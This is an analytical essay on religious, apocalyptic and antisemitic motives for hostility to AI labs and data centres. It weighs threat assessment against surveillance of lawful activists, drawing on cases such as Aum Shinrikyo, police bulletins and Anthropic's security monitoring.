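By the summer of 2026 Texas had 335 data centres in operation and at least 248 more planned. The Texas Tribune reported that some residents who oppose them give religious reasons. The Rev. Becca Edwards, of the interfaith group Texas Impact, argues that people of faith have a duty to see that everyone has enough water and energy. Rabbi Jennie Rosenn, who leads a Jewish climate group, cites Jewish teachings about avoiding waste and protecting the vulnerable. People who are not religious could oppose the data centres for much the same reasons.

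Christians in Texas disagree about data centres. Wayne Christian, a Republican on the commission that regulates the Texas oil and gas industry, supports them and points out that Christians also embraced the printing press. Clayton Tucker, a Catholic Democrat who ran for agriculture commissioner, compares them to the apple in the Garden of Eden. Their water use first caught his attention, however, and he says openly that biblical stories give the argument extra weight. In a June poll, 71 percent of Democrats and 44 percent of Republicans in Texas opposed data centres, so the opposition is much broader than any religious movement.

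The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is a formal letter on Catholic teaching about AI. The Pope signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers, which suggests that he sees AI partly as a question about labour. *Rerum Novarum* defended fair wages and workers' associations, but it also told workers never to injure an employer, damage his property or use violence for their cause. Catholics who follow that tradition may criticise a lab harshly but may not attack it.

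### AI in prophecies about the end of the world

Matt Long, who sits on a development commission in Hood County, Texas, has religious concerns about AI as well as concerns about water. In April he asked Granbury's city council whether negotiating with Google, Meta and Amazon was "making a deal with the devil". He cites chapter 13 of the Book of Revelation, in which nobody can buy or sell without the mark of a beast, and he expects AI to let the authorities track people's movements and money.

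This sounds more alarming than a complaint about water, but Long has responded by speaking at public meetings and holding prayer meetings at home. He admires people who refuse to comply, which isn't the same as admiring violence. Apocalyptic belief can even discourage violence, because someone who expects God to defeat evil doesn't need to do it himself.

Belief in the end times is also too common to be a useful warning sign. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39 percent of American adults said humanity was living in the end times. That is about 100 million people, and almost none of them will attack anyone over AI.

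Some of these prophecies cast opponents of technology, rather than labs, as the villains. In September 2025 Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, a deceiver who in Christian tradition gains power before Christ returns. SpaceDaily quotes him as saying "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science". His examples were the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that advanced AI would kill everyone.

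According to *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Thiel regards such people as "legionnaires" who unknowingly help to build the institutions an Antichrist would need, such as worldwide treaties and agreed pauses in AI development. He repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026. Fortune (2026) cited a critical article which said that his description fitted "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress". The National Catholic Reporter reported that he later accused Pope Leo of being a Chinese communist agent and hinted that Pope Francis was an Antichrist figure.

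Lichtenberg notes that the theory suits an investor who would profit from lighter regulation. His better objection is that it ends debate, because nobody can discuss a rule in good faith while believing that it serves the Antichrist. Thiel calls supporters of such rules naive, not wicked, and there is no report of him urging violence. But if a listener took the theory as a reason to attack, the targets would be AI's critics and regulators, and possibly a lab's own safety researchers.

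Islamic tradition has a similar figure, the Dajjal, who will use false miracles to make people worship him. In one account, he brings rain to those who accept him and drought to those who refuse. In another, devils appear to a man in the form of his dead parents. In *The Dajjal Will Need Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the Islamic Human Rights Commission, Jordão suggests that a device might fake this by recognising a man's face, finding his parents on social media and projecting speaking images of them.

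The essay is speculative, and its discussion of rain relies on unproven rumours about weather weapons. But Jordão's main fear, which many secular critics share, is that a few men, or one, will use AI to control everybody else. He worries less about AI escaping human control. Believers who accept his argument have a reason to distrust miracles and powerful technology companies, but this falls far short of a reason to bomb those companies.

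### Religious words in a secular complaint

Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home, allegedly wrote in a letter to Altman that if Altman lived "by some miracle", he should take this as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself" (Local News Matters, 2026).

One can test whether religion was the motive by removing the religious words and checking whether the reasons for the attack remain. Here they do, because neither Moreno-Gama's alleged fear of extinction nor his alleged call to kill AI executives depends on belief in God. The "sign" was also meant for Altman to read after the attack, and in that passage, at least, Moreno-Gama didn't claim to have received one himself. If he had written elsewhere that God ordered him to kill, the result would be different, because removing that order would remove his reason to act.

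The word "demon" is harder to interpret. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, says of AI, "We are summoning the demon," and makes his case in openly theological terms. Elon Musk used almost the same words in 2014, years before he founded the lab xAI, as a metaphor for losing control of a machine. *Silicon Rebellion*, whose author co-founded an AI company, treats Bannon and the atheist Yudkowsky as talking about the same threat. A security team that searched messages for such words would probably find very few threats among the metaphors, jokes and sermons.

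### Has anyone attacked a lab for religious reasons?

No publicly known attack or credible plot against a frontier lab has had a religious motive. A few cases come close enough to need explaining.

In June 2025 the leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen threatened Elon Musk and President Trump in a video that also showed the logos of Musk's businesses. He cited the war in Gaza, according to CTV News. The group says it has a religious duty to fight, but it seems to have chosen these targets for political reasons, and Musk would have been an obvious choice even if he had never owned an AI company. The threat still deserves attention because the same branch put Stéphane Charbonnier, editor of the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, on a wanted list in 2013 and claimed responsibility after gunmen killed him in 2015.

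ISIS-K, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan, wants its supporters to use AI. Its English-language magazine recommends chatbots for research and propaganda but warns readers not to reveal sensitive information to them, according to Small Wars Journal's *ISIS-K and AI* (2026). Harici's headline goes further: *ISIL orders supporters to master AI as a ‘religious obligation’*. This suggests that a lab is more likely to encounter the group's supporters as customers misusing a model than as attackers of the lab itself, although a group can also attack a company whose products it uses.

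An alleged American plot has a stronger connection with religion but a weaker one with labs. In June 2026 the authorities arrested five people over an alleged plan to attack a martial-arts event at the White House, and prosecutors charged them with conspiracy to commit murder. Data centres were one of the group's several grievances, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Larsen's *UFC Plot Was Christian Extremism* draws on FBI affidavits, one of which describes a journal whose owner allegedly wrote that a group of people worships a demonic figure and sacrifices children to it. If so, religious ideas may have influenced at least one person involved.

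Iran's security chief has threatened to strike AI data centres if the war with the United States resumes. *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* (Warwick, 2026) reports that some Americans responded by sending in the addresses of sites, including some in Texas. Although Iran's government is also religious, this threat is military because it depends on the war resuming, while a religious objection to AI would apply just as much in peacetime.

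Sometimes the motive is unknown. Prosecutors in Arizona accuse a 23-year-old man of planting a bomb that injured him and caused nearly $148,000 of damage at a substation serving a data centre. The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) reported the indictment in November. Until investigators give a motive, the case is not evidence for either a religious or an economic explanation.

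### How Aum Shinrikyo became violent

The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known modern example of an apocalyptic religion that turned to mass murder. It began as a small yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, later predicted a catastrophic war that only the spiritually prepared would survive. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, and more than a thousand of them had given up their families and property to live in its communes.

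The violence started inside the group. In 1988 a follower died during a harsh ascetic exercise, and Aum hid the death. A few months later members killed another follower who knew about it and wanted to leave. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was helping members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara justified such killings with *poa*, a Buddhist term for guiding a soul at death. He twisted it to mean that a guru could save people from bad karma by having them killed.

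In 1990 Aum put up 25 candidates for parliament, all of whom lost, and soon afterwards began trying to make biological weapons. It had more success with sarin, a nerve gas. In 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against it. On 20 March 1995 it released more on the Tokyo underground, largely to disrupt police raids it expected. That attack killed at least 13 people and injured thousands.

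The scholar of religion Catherine Wessinger calls Aum a "fragile" group, one that uses violence to protect its ultimate goal when that goal seems to be slipping away. This fragility explains more about Aum's violence than the prophecy does. A book about Nostradamus's predictions of doom had sold millions of copies in Japan since the 1970s, and its readers did not carry out gas attacks. Aum's members had a leader they couldn't contradict, a doctrine that presented murder as a kindness, and earlier crimes to conceal. They had also cut themselves off from most of the people who might have talked them out of violence.

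Very little of this applies to the Texas campaigners. Long has no commune and no power over his allies, some of whom he describes as "liberal white women". They argue in public and can win. A small, closed group that expected AI to end the world would fit the pattern better, particularly if its members had already hurt one another.

The comparison also fails because Aum embraced technology. It recruited chemists and physicists, and in 1994 members broke into a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries site in Hiroshima to steal documents about weapons. A modern Aum might well want a lab's model for its own use, especially a copy without safeguards, and would then have no reason to destroy the lab. Labs should therefore consider such groups when protecting their weights as well as their staff. Aum had far more money than the $1 million budget RAND gives its OC3 attackers, though spending it on chemists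 wouldn't have made the group good at hacking.

### How strong the religious threat is

Religion currently looks like a weaker motive for attacking labs than fear of extinction, and much weaker than the reasons states have for stealing from them. There are no known religious attacks on labs, and we would probably have heard about any that had happened, because people who kill for a faith usually want the world to know why. A lack of known cases is weaker evidence that espionage hasn't happened, since spies try to avoid notice.

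That is less reassuring about the future, because religious interest in AI is growing quickly and the papal encyclical is only a few months old. More sermons against data centres wouldn't change the assessment much, but it would change a great deal if a preacher identified one lab's chief executive as the Antichrist and told devoted followers to act, because people can't bargain with someone they consider the enemy of God the way they can with an executive they consider greedy.

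### Hostility towards Jews

Someone who attacks a lab's leader for being Jewish also has a motive connected with religion, but that motive is hatred of the victim's faith or ancestry. Neither the attacker nor the victim needs to be religious.

Antisemitic conspiracy theorists claim that Jews secretly control powerful institutions. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery first published in Russia in 1903, made this claim about banks and newspapers, among other things. The claim is easy to extend to AI companies because a few people run a technology that affects everyone and hardly anyone understands, and some of those people, including Altman, are Jewish. The theory directs a reasonable concern about concentrated power at Jews.

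Such theories have led to murder. In 2018 a gunman killed 11 worshippers at a synagogue in Pittsburgh because he believed that a Jewish charity was bringing "invaders" into the United States. Someone who believed that Jews were using AI to take away jobs might likewise attack a junior researcher with a Jewish surname, or a congregation with no connection to AI.

The danger may also rise and fall with events unrelated to AI. The Anti-Defamation League counted 3,697 antisemitic incidents in the United States in 2022 and 8,873 in 2023, the year the war in Gaza began. Less than half of the increase came from a decision to count some anti-Israel rallies.

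A Jewish target doesn't prove an antisemitic motive. Investigators attribute the attack on Sam Altman's home, for example, to fear that AI will cause human extinction. The Soufan Center found that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk were both frequent targets of online hostility, in discussions that often mentioned executives' wealth. Zuckerberg is Jewish and Musk isn't, so resentment of billionaires could explain much of the hostility. Similarly, objecting to a lab's contract with the Israeli military isn't in itself antisemitic, but Jewish staff have good reason to worry about a colleague who thinks the contract proves that Jews run the lab.

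## Telling a threat from lawful opposition

Angry or apocalyptic language is too common to identify the few people who will attack someone, so threat assessment specialists concentrate on what a person does. They judge from this conduct whether the person is moving towards violence against a particular target, and work out what might stop them. By contrast, monitoring people for their views starts with everyone who holds an opinion and looks for the dangerous few among them.

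### Signs in a person's conduct

Modern threat assessment draws heavily on a US Secret Service study from the 1990s, in which Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans since 1949 or had come close. Fewer than a tenth had sent a threat to the target or the police, though most had hinted at an attack to someone, in speech or writing. Fein and Vossekuil concluded that making a threat is different from posing one. Someone who sends a furious email may intend nothing further, and someone who has just bought a gun for an attack has good reason not to reveal it.

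The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and his colleagues later named the main warning signs. Fixation is a preoccupation with a person or cause that crowds out work and friends. Leakage is telling a third party about a planned attack. Pathway behaviour is preparation, such as compiling a list of targets or getting a weapon. One sign alone is weak evidence. Many people are fixated on AI, for example, including many who build it. Assessors therefore look for several signs together.

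Fortune (2026) reports that the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home had allegedly travelled there from Texas and carried a document about AI executives. That conduct would have been just as alarming whatever his complaint was.

| What someone notices | Likely explanation | What would make it worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about electricity bills | Local politics | Nothing in the complaint itself |
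| Photographs of a data centre | A planning hearing, journalism, curiosity | Talk of an attack, or attempts to get inside |
| A post about burning down data centres | Exaggeration | A named site or person, and signs of preparation |
| Repeated letters to one executive | Campaigning | Visits to the executive's home, or talk of having no other option |

American law protects most of the middle column and some very unpleasant speech, including praise of violence in general terms. The government can punish incitement only if the speaker intends imminent lawbreaking and is likely to cause it. It can punish a serious threat against someone if the speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that it would seem threatening.

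### A test that is 99 percent accurate

Suppose 1,000,000 people criticise AI companies online and 10 of them would attack somebody. Software reads all their posts and correctly classifies both attackers and non-attackers 99 percent of the time.

- Attackers flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Innocent people flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

The software flags about 10 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so each person flagged has roughly a 0.1 percent chance of being an attacker. Spending ten hours investigating each person would take 100,000 hours, or a year for 50 full-time staff. For even half of those flagged to be attackers, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 innocent people.

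Nobody has a test this good for predicting violence, and the few known attacks over AI provide far too little data to build one. A test that correctly identified 80 percent of attackers and cleared 80 percent of everyone else would miss two of the attackers and flag 200,000 innocent people.

Threat assessment starts with a much smaller group. Suppose a lab learns in one year of 200 people who have followed staff, tried to enter its offices or written about killing a named executive, and that two of them would attack. An assessment that was 90 percent accurate would flag an average of 1.8 people who would attack and about 20 who would not. About one in 12 of those flagged would attack, compared with one in 1,000 for the software, even though the assessment is less accurate. These numbers are invented, but the improvement comes from starting with conduct that is rare among harmless people.

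The harm done by a mistake also depends on how an assessor responds to a worrying report. Speaking to an innocent man's family or helping him get psychiatric care does much less damage than a dawn raid.

### The police documents

In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents about "anti-tech violent extremism". According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*, they came from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. The documents, which include an assessment by New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau, describe public anger over AI, data centres and job losses as a concern (Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*). They list watching data centres among suspicious activities (Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might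 land you on a law enforcement watchlist*, 2026).

In a December 2025 bulletin, Philadelphia's fusion centre warned that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centres, according to The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026). The centre also acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans" to attack any in the area. Its evidence included a user who wanted to "burn down" data centres and an anarchist blog post that borrowed its title from the revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*.

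The bulletin listed signs that the threat might be growing. Small acts of vandalism were among them, but so were online calls for boycotts, "disruptive First Amendment activity" and extensive criticism of higher electricity bills. (The First Amendment protects free speech and peaceful protest.)

Those last signs are nearly useless for finding attackers, because seven in ten Americans oppose having a data centre near them, according to a Gallup poll that The Intercept cites.

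The bulletin reported that people commenting on a meme about sabotage had discussed a proposed Amazon site as a "potential target". An analyst could reasonably have checked whether any of them had done more than comment. The meme itself was poor evidence of a threat to that site, because The Intercept found versions of it elsewhere that had nothing to do with any particular site.

Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, called the bulletin "a very dangerous attempt" to portray protected political activity as leading to something worse. The police replied that such assessments are meant to provide awareness, "not to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". But an officer who reads that protesting is an indicator of extremism may well treat protesters differently, whatever the author intended.

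Private firms supply some of this intelligence. One of them, SITE, flagged a video about the effects of a Meta data centre on its neighbours in Georgia, though nothing in the video advocated violence. *Feds Targeting “Anti-Tech Extremism” as AI Backlash Spreads*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, reports the example along with SITE's defence. SITE's founder, Rita Katz, argued that even trolling can be informative if it reveals the mood of communities linked to real harm. She had also seen a notable rise in online threats to sabotage data centres.

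Fusion centres have made similar judgments about other technologies. One bulletin on opponents of Flock's number-plate cameras mentioned calls for sabotage on a neo-Nazi forum, but 404 Media found nothing in the bulletin to indicate that neo-Nazis had targeted any cameras. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologised after the state paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking. When police put peaceful campaigners in the same report as neo-Nazis, they make the campaigners look more dangerous without learning anything about them.

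### What Anthropic monitors

On 10 September 2026 the news site Cybernews claimed that Anthropic was developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists (Krištopaitytė, 2026). The American Prospect had made the same claim a day earlier, in an investigation by Boguslaw that relied on job advertisements and a podcast interview with Anthropic security managers.

The advertisements list activism as a threat. Anthropic's *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* is an advertisement for someone to "identify, assess, and track" threats that include terrorism, crime, activism and attacks by states. Boguslaw quotes an August advertisement for a more junior post that uses almost the same words and adds "investigate". Neither advertisement limits activism to violent or unlawful kinds.

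In the podcast, a manager said that Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about unfolding events, gave Anthropic about an hour's warning that a protest would start earlier than planned. Anthropic took a visiting executive to a hotel's service entrance to avoid the crowd. Another manager spoke of moving towards "predictive and preventative" work. The phrase "pre-crime" comes from Boguslaw, not Anthropic.

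Anthropic also assesses individuals. *Protective Intelligence Specialist*, an earlier job advertisement, describes investigations of "persons of interest" to judge whether threats are credible. It lists experience with WAVR-21, a structured guide to assessing the risk of workplace violence, as a qualification. This is conventional threat assessment, though the job also involves monitoring social media and the dark web.

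Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect's request for comment. In July, it told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process".

This evidence shows that Anthropic watches for protests near its staff and counts activism among the threats it tracks. It doesn't show a system built specifically to follow anti-AI activists, so the Cybernews headline goes too far. It also doesn't rule out files on peaceful campaigners, because Anthropic hasn't explained what it records about them or how long it keeps the records. The company could replace "activism" with "violence or unlawful disruption" in the job description without giving anything up, and its analysts would then know to leave lawful campaigners alone. The First Amendment doesn't require them to do so, because it restrains the government and not private companies.

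### Reporting a customer to the police

Labs can also read some of what people tell their chatbots. A man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". Anthropic told San Francisco police that the man was going to kill everyone at the company, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. Police neither arrested nor charged him, and he later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking.

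Reporting him was defensible because he had named a target and claimed to have a weapon, which goes beyond expressing a political opinion. But Anthropic cited its own policy and refused to give police the messages, so officers couldn't judge for themselves whether he sounded serious, and an innocent man couldn't easily use the context to clear himself.

A company can also make the mistake of not reporting a possible threat. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account for misuse but didn't report it to the police. Eight months later, in February 2026, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Mother Jones, 2026). Local police already knew about other worrying behaviour, and a report might have given them more information, but nobody can know whether it would have prevented the killings.

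Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, expects labs to report too many people. A lab that does not report a customer may face serious liability if a crime follows, whereas a mistaken report mostly harms the customer. Labs could make over-reporting easier to judge by publishing how many people they report each year and how many of those the police later charge.

### The case for watching more widely

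Threat assessment can't help with an attacker nobody has reported. Most of the attackers in the Secret Service study never warned their targets, so a lab that waits for a threatening letter will probably miss the people it most needs to find. But many attackers do reveal something in public, and a team that reads public posts may notice it in time.

The danger is also real. On 15 April 2026, a man followed an employee through a door into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The same month, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes both incidents. Threats against AI executives rose sevenfold in 2026, according to *Anthropic spent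 $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026). Some of that rise may come from companies looking harder for threats, but a company that ignored it would be failing its staff.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring finds the right people. The Journal reported that Anthropic's security team was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to police. This would be more convincing if the company disclosed how many people it was tracking in total. Several matches from a list of 50 would be stronger evidence than several from a list of 10,000, which might be luck.

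Advance notice of a protest can be good for protesters as well. If an executive's bodyguards unexpectedly meet an angry crowd, someone may panic and get hurt. The lab can read public announcements to avoid this without preventing anyone from protesting, and it doesn't need to know who attended.

### The securitisation objection

Critics of wider monitoring fear that securitisation, which means treating a political dispute as a problem for policing and surveillance, will cause some of the violence it is supposed to prevent. If residents learn that police regard complaints about electricity bills as a warning sign, some will stop attending meetings. Moderates may leave first because they have the least reason to put up with suspicion, and those who remain will then hear fewer arguments against violence. People who already doubted that lawful opposition works will also have a new reason to doubt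 it.

The sociologist Dieter Rucht compared the anti-nuclear movements of the United States, France and West Germany in a 1990 article. American opponents could use licensing hearings, courts and state referendums, and mostly kept to these and to peaceful civil disobedience. About 1,400 people were arrested after occupying the Seabrook site in New Hampshire in 1977, but there was no serious violence. French and West German opponents faced governments more determined to build, and they fought the police at several sites. In July 1977 a police grenade killed a teacher, Vital Michalon, at a demonstration against the Creys-Malville reactor in France.

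Mass protest in France declined after that, but in January 1982 someone fired rocket-propelled grenades at the unfinished reactor. Chaïm Nissim, who had since been a Green politician in Geneva, admitted in 2003 to firing them. Tough policing may therefore reduce the number of protesters while leaving a few who are willing to use serious violence, though a single attack can't establish that.

The comparison supports the claim that people use lawful channels when those channels offer a real chance of winning. It is weaker evidence about surveillance, partly because reading someone's public posts is much milder than firing grenades at them. The three countries also differed in many other ways, and West German courts halted work at some sites, including Brokdorf, where protesters still fought large battles with police. Violence by protesters also provokes harsher policing, so cause and effect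 run in both directions.

Secrecy further complicates the objection, because the Philadelphia bulletin could hardly have discouraged residents before they knew about it. Researchers could check whether attendance at planning hearings near Philadelphia fell relative to similar places after The Intercept published the bulletin.

The objection to monitoring is strongest where it makes critics less willing to help a lab. Campaigners are often the first to notice that someone in their group has begun to talk about killing, and they are more likely to call the police if they don't expect to be monitored themselves. A lab that limits its monitoring to threats, preparation for violence and the timing of nearby protests keeps most of the benefit without giving campaigners that reason to stay silent.

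### Protecting staff and their homes

Protecting an executive usually means drivers, bodyguards, planned routes and changes to the home. Anthropic's advertisement for a protective intelligence specialist includes assessments of executives' homes, in which a specialist looks for weaknesses such as poor locks or a badly lit entrance. Security teams also try to get home addresses removed from websites that sell them. Matt Dumpert of the security firm Kroll warned that AI has made it easier to gather and spread information about where executives are and how they live (Fortune, 2025).

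Lin reports that Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Amodei in 2025, more than four times his salary but a fraction of what Meta spends on Mark Zuckerberg. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other AI companies are also spending millions on their executives' security.

Others get far less of this protection. A survey by the security company Allied found that 40 percent of technology companies protect executives and 31 percent also protect their families, Fortune reported. Guarding every employee's home would be very expensive. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which at $22 an hour costs about $193,000 in wages alone, or about $193 million for 1,000 homes.

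Threats already extend beyond executives. San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the alleged threat to skin children was aimed at staff in general. Researchers whose names are on papers and whose addresses are online could face more danger if attackers switch to less protected targets.

A lab can reduce this exposure by assigning protection according to threat rather than rank. A junior engineer who has been followed home may need a month with a bodyguard more than a vice-president who has received no threats. Other measures are cheap enough to offer everyone, such as removing home addresses from public listings, staffing a phone line at night, and paying for a hotel room while the security team investigates. Receptionists and contractors should get these too, because they are the first people an intruder meets.

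The guards are exposed as well, and some of them earn roughly the $22 an hour used in the calculation above. Boguslaw reports that in late summer 2026 the guards who patrol OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices authorised a strike over stalled pay talks. "Who can survive with $22 an hour in San Francisco?" asked David Huerta, the president of their union. Anthropic advised its employees to work from home, where most of them presumably have no guards.
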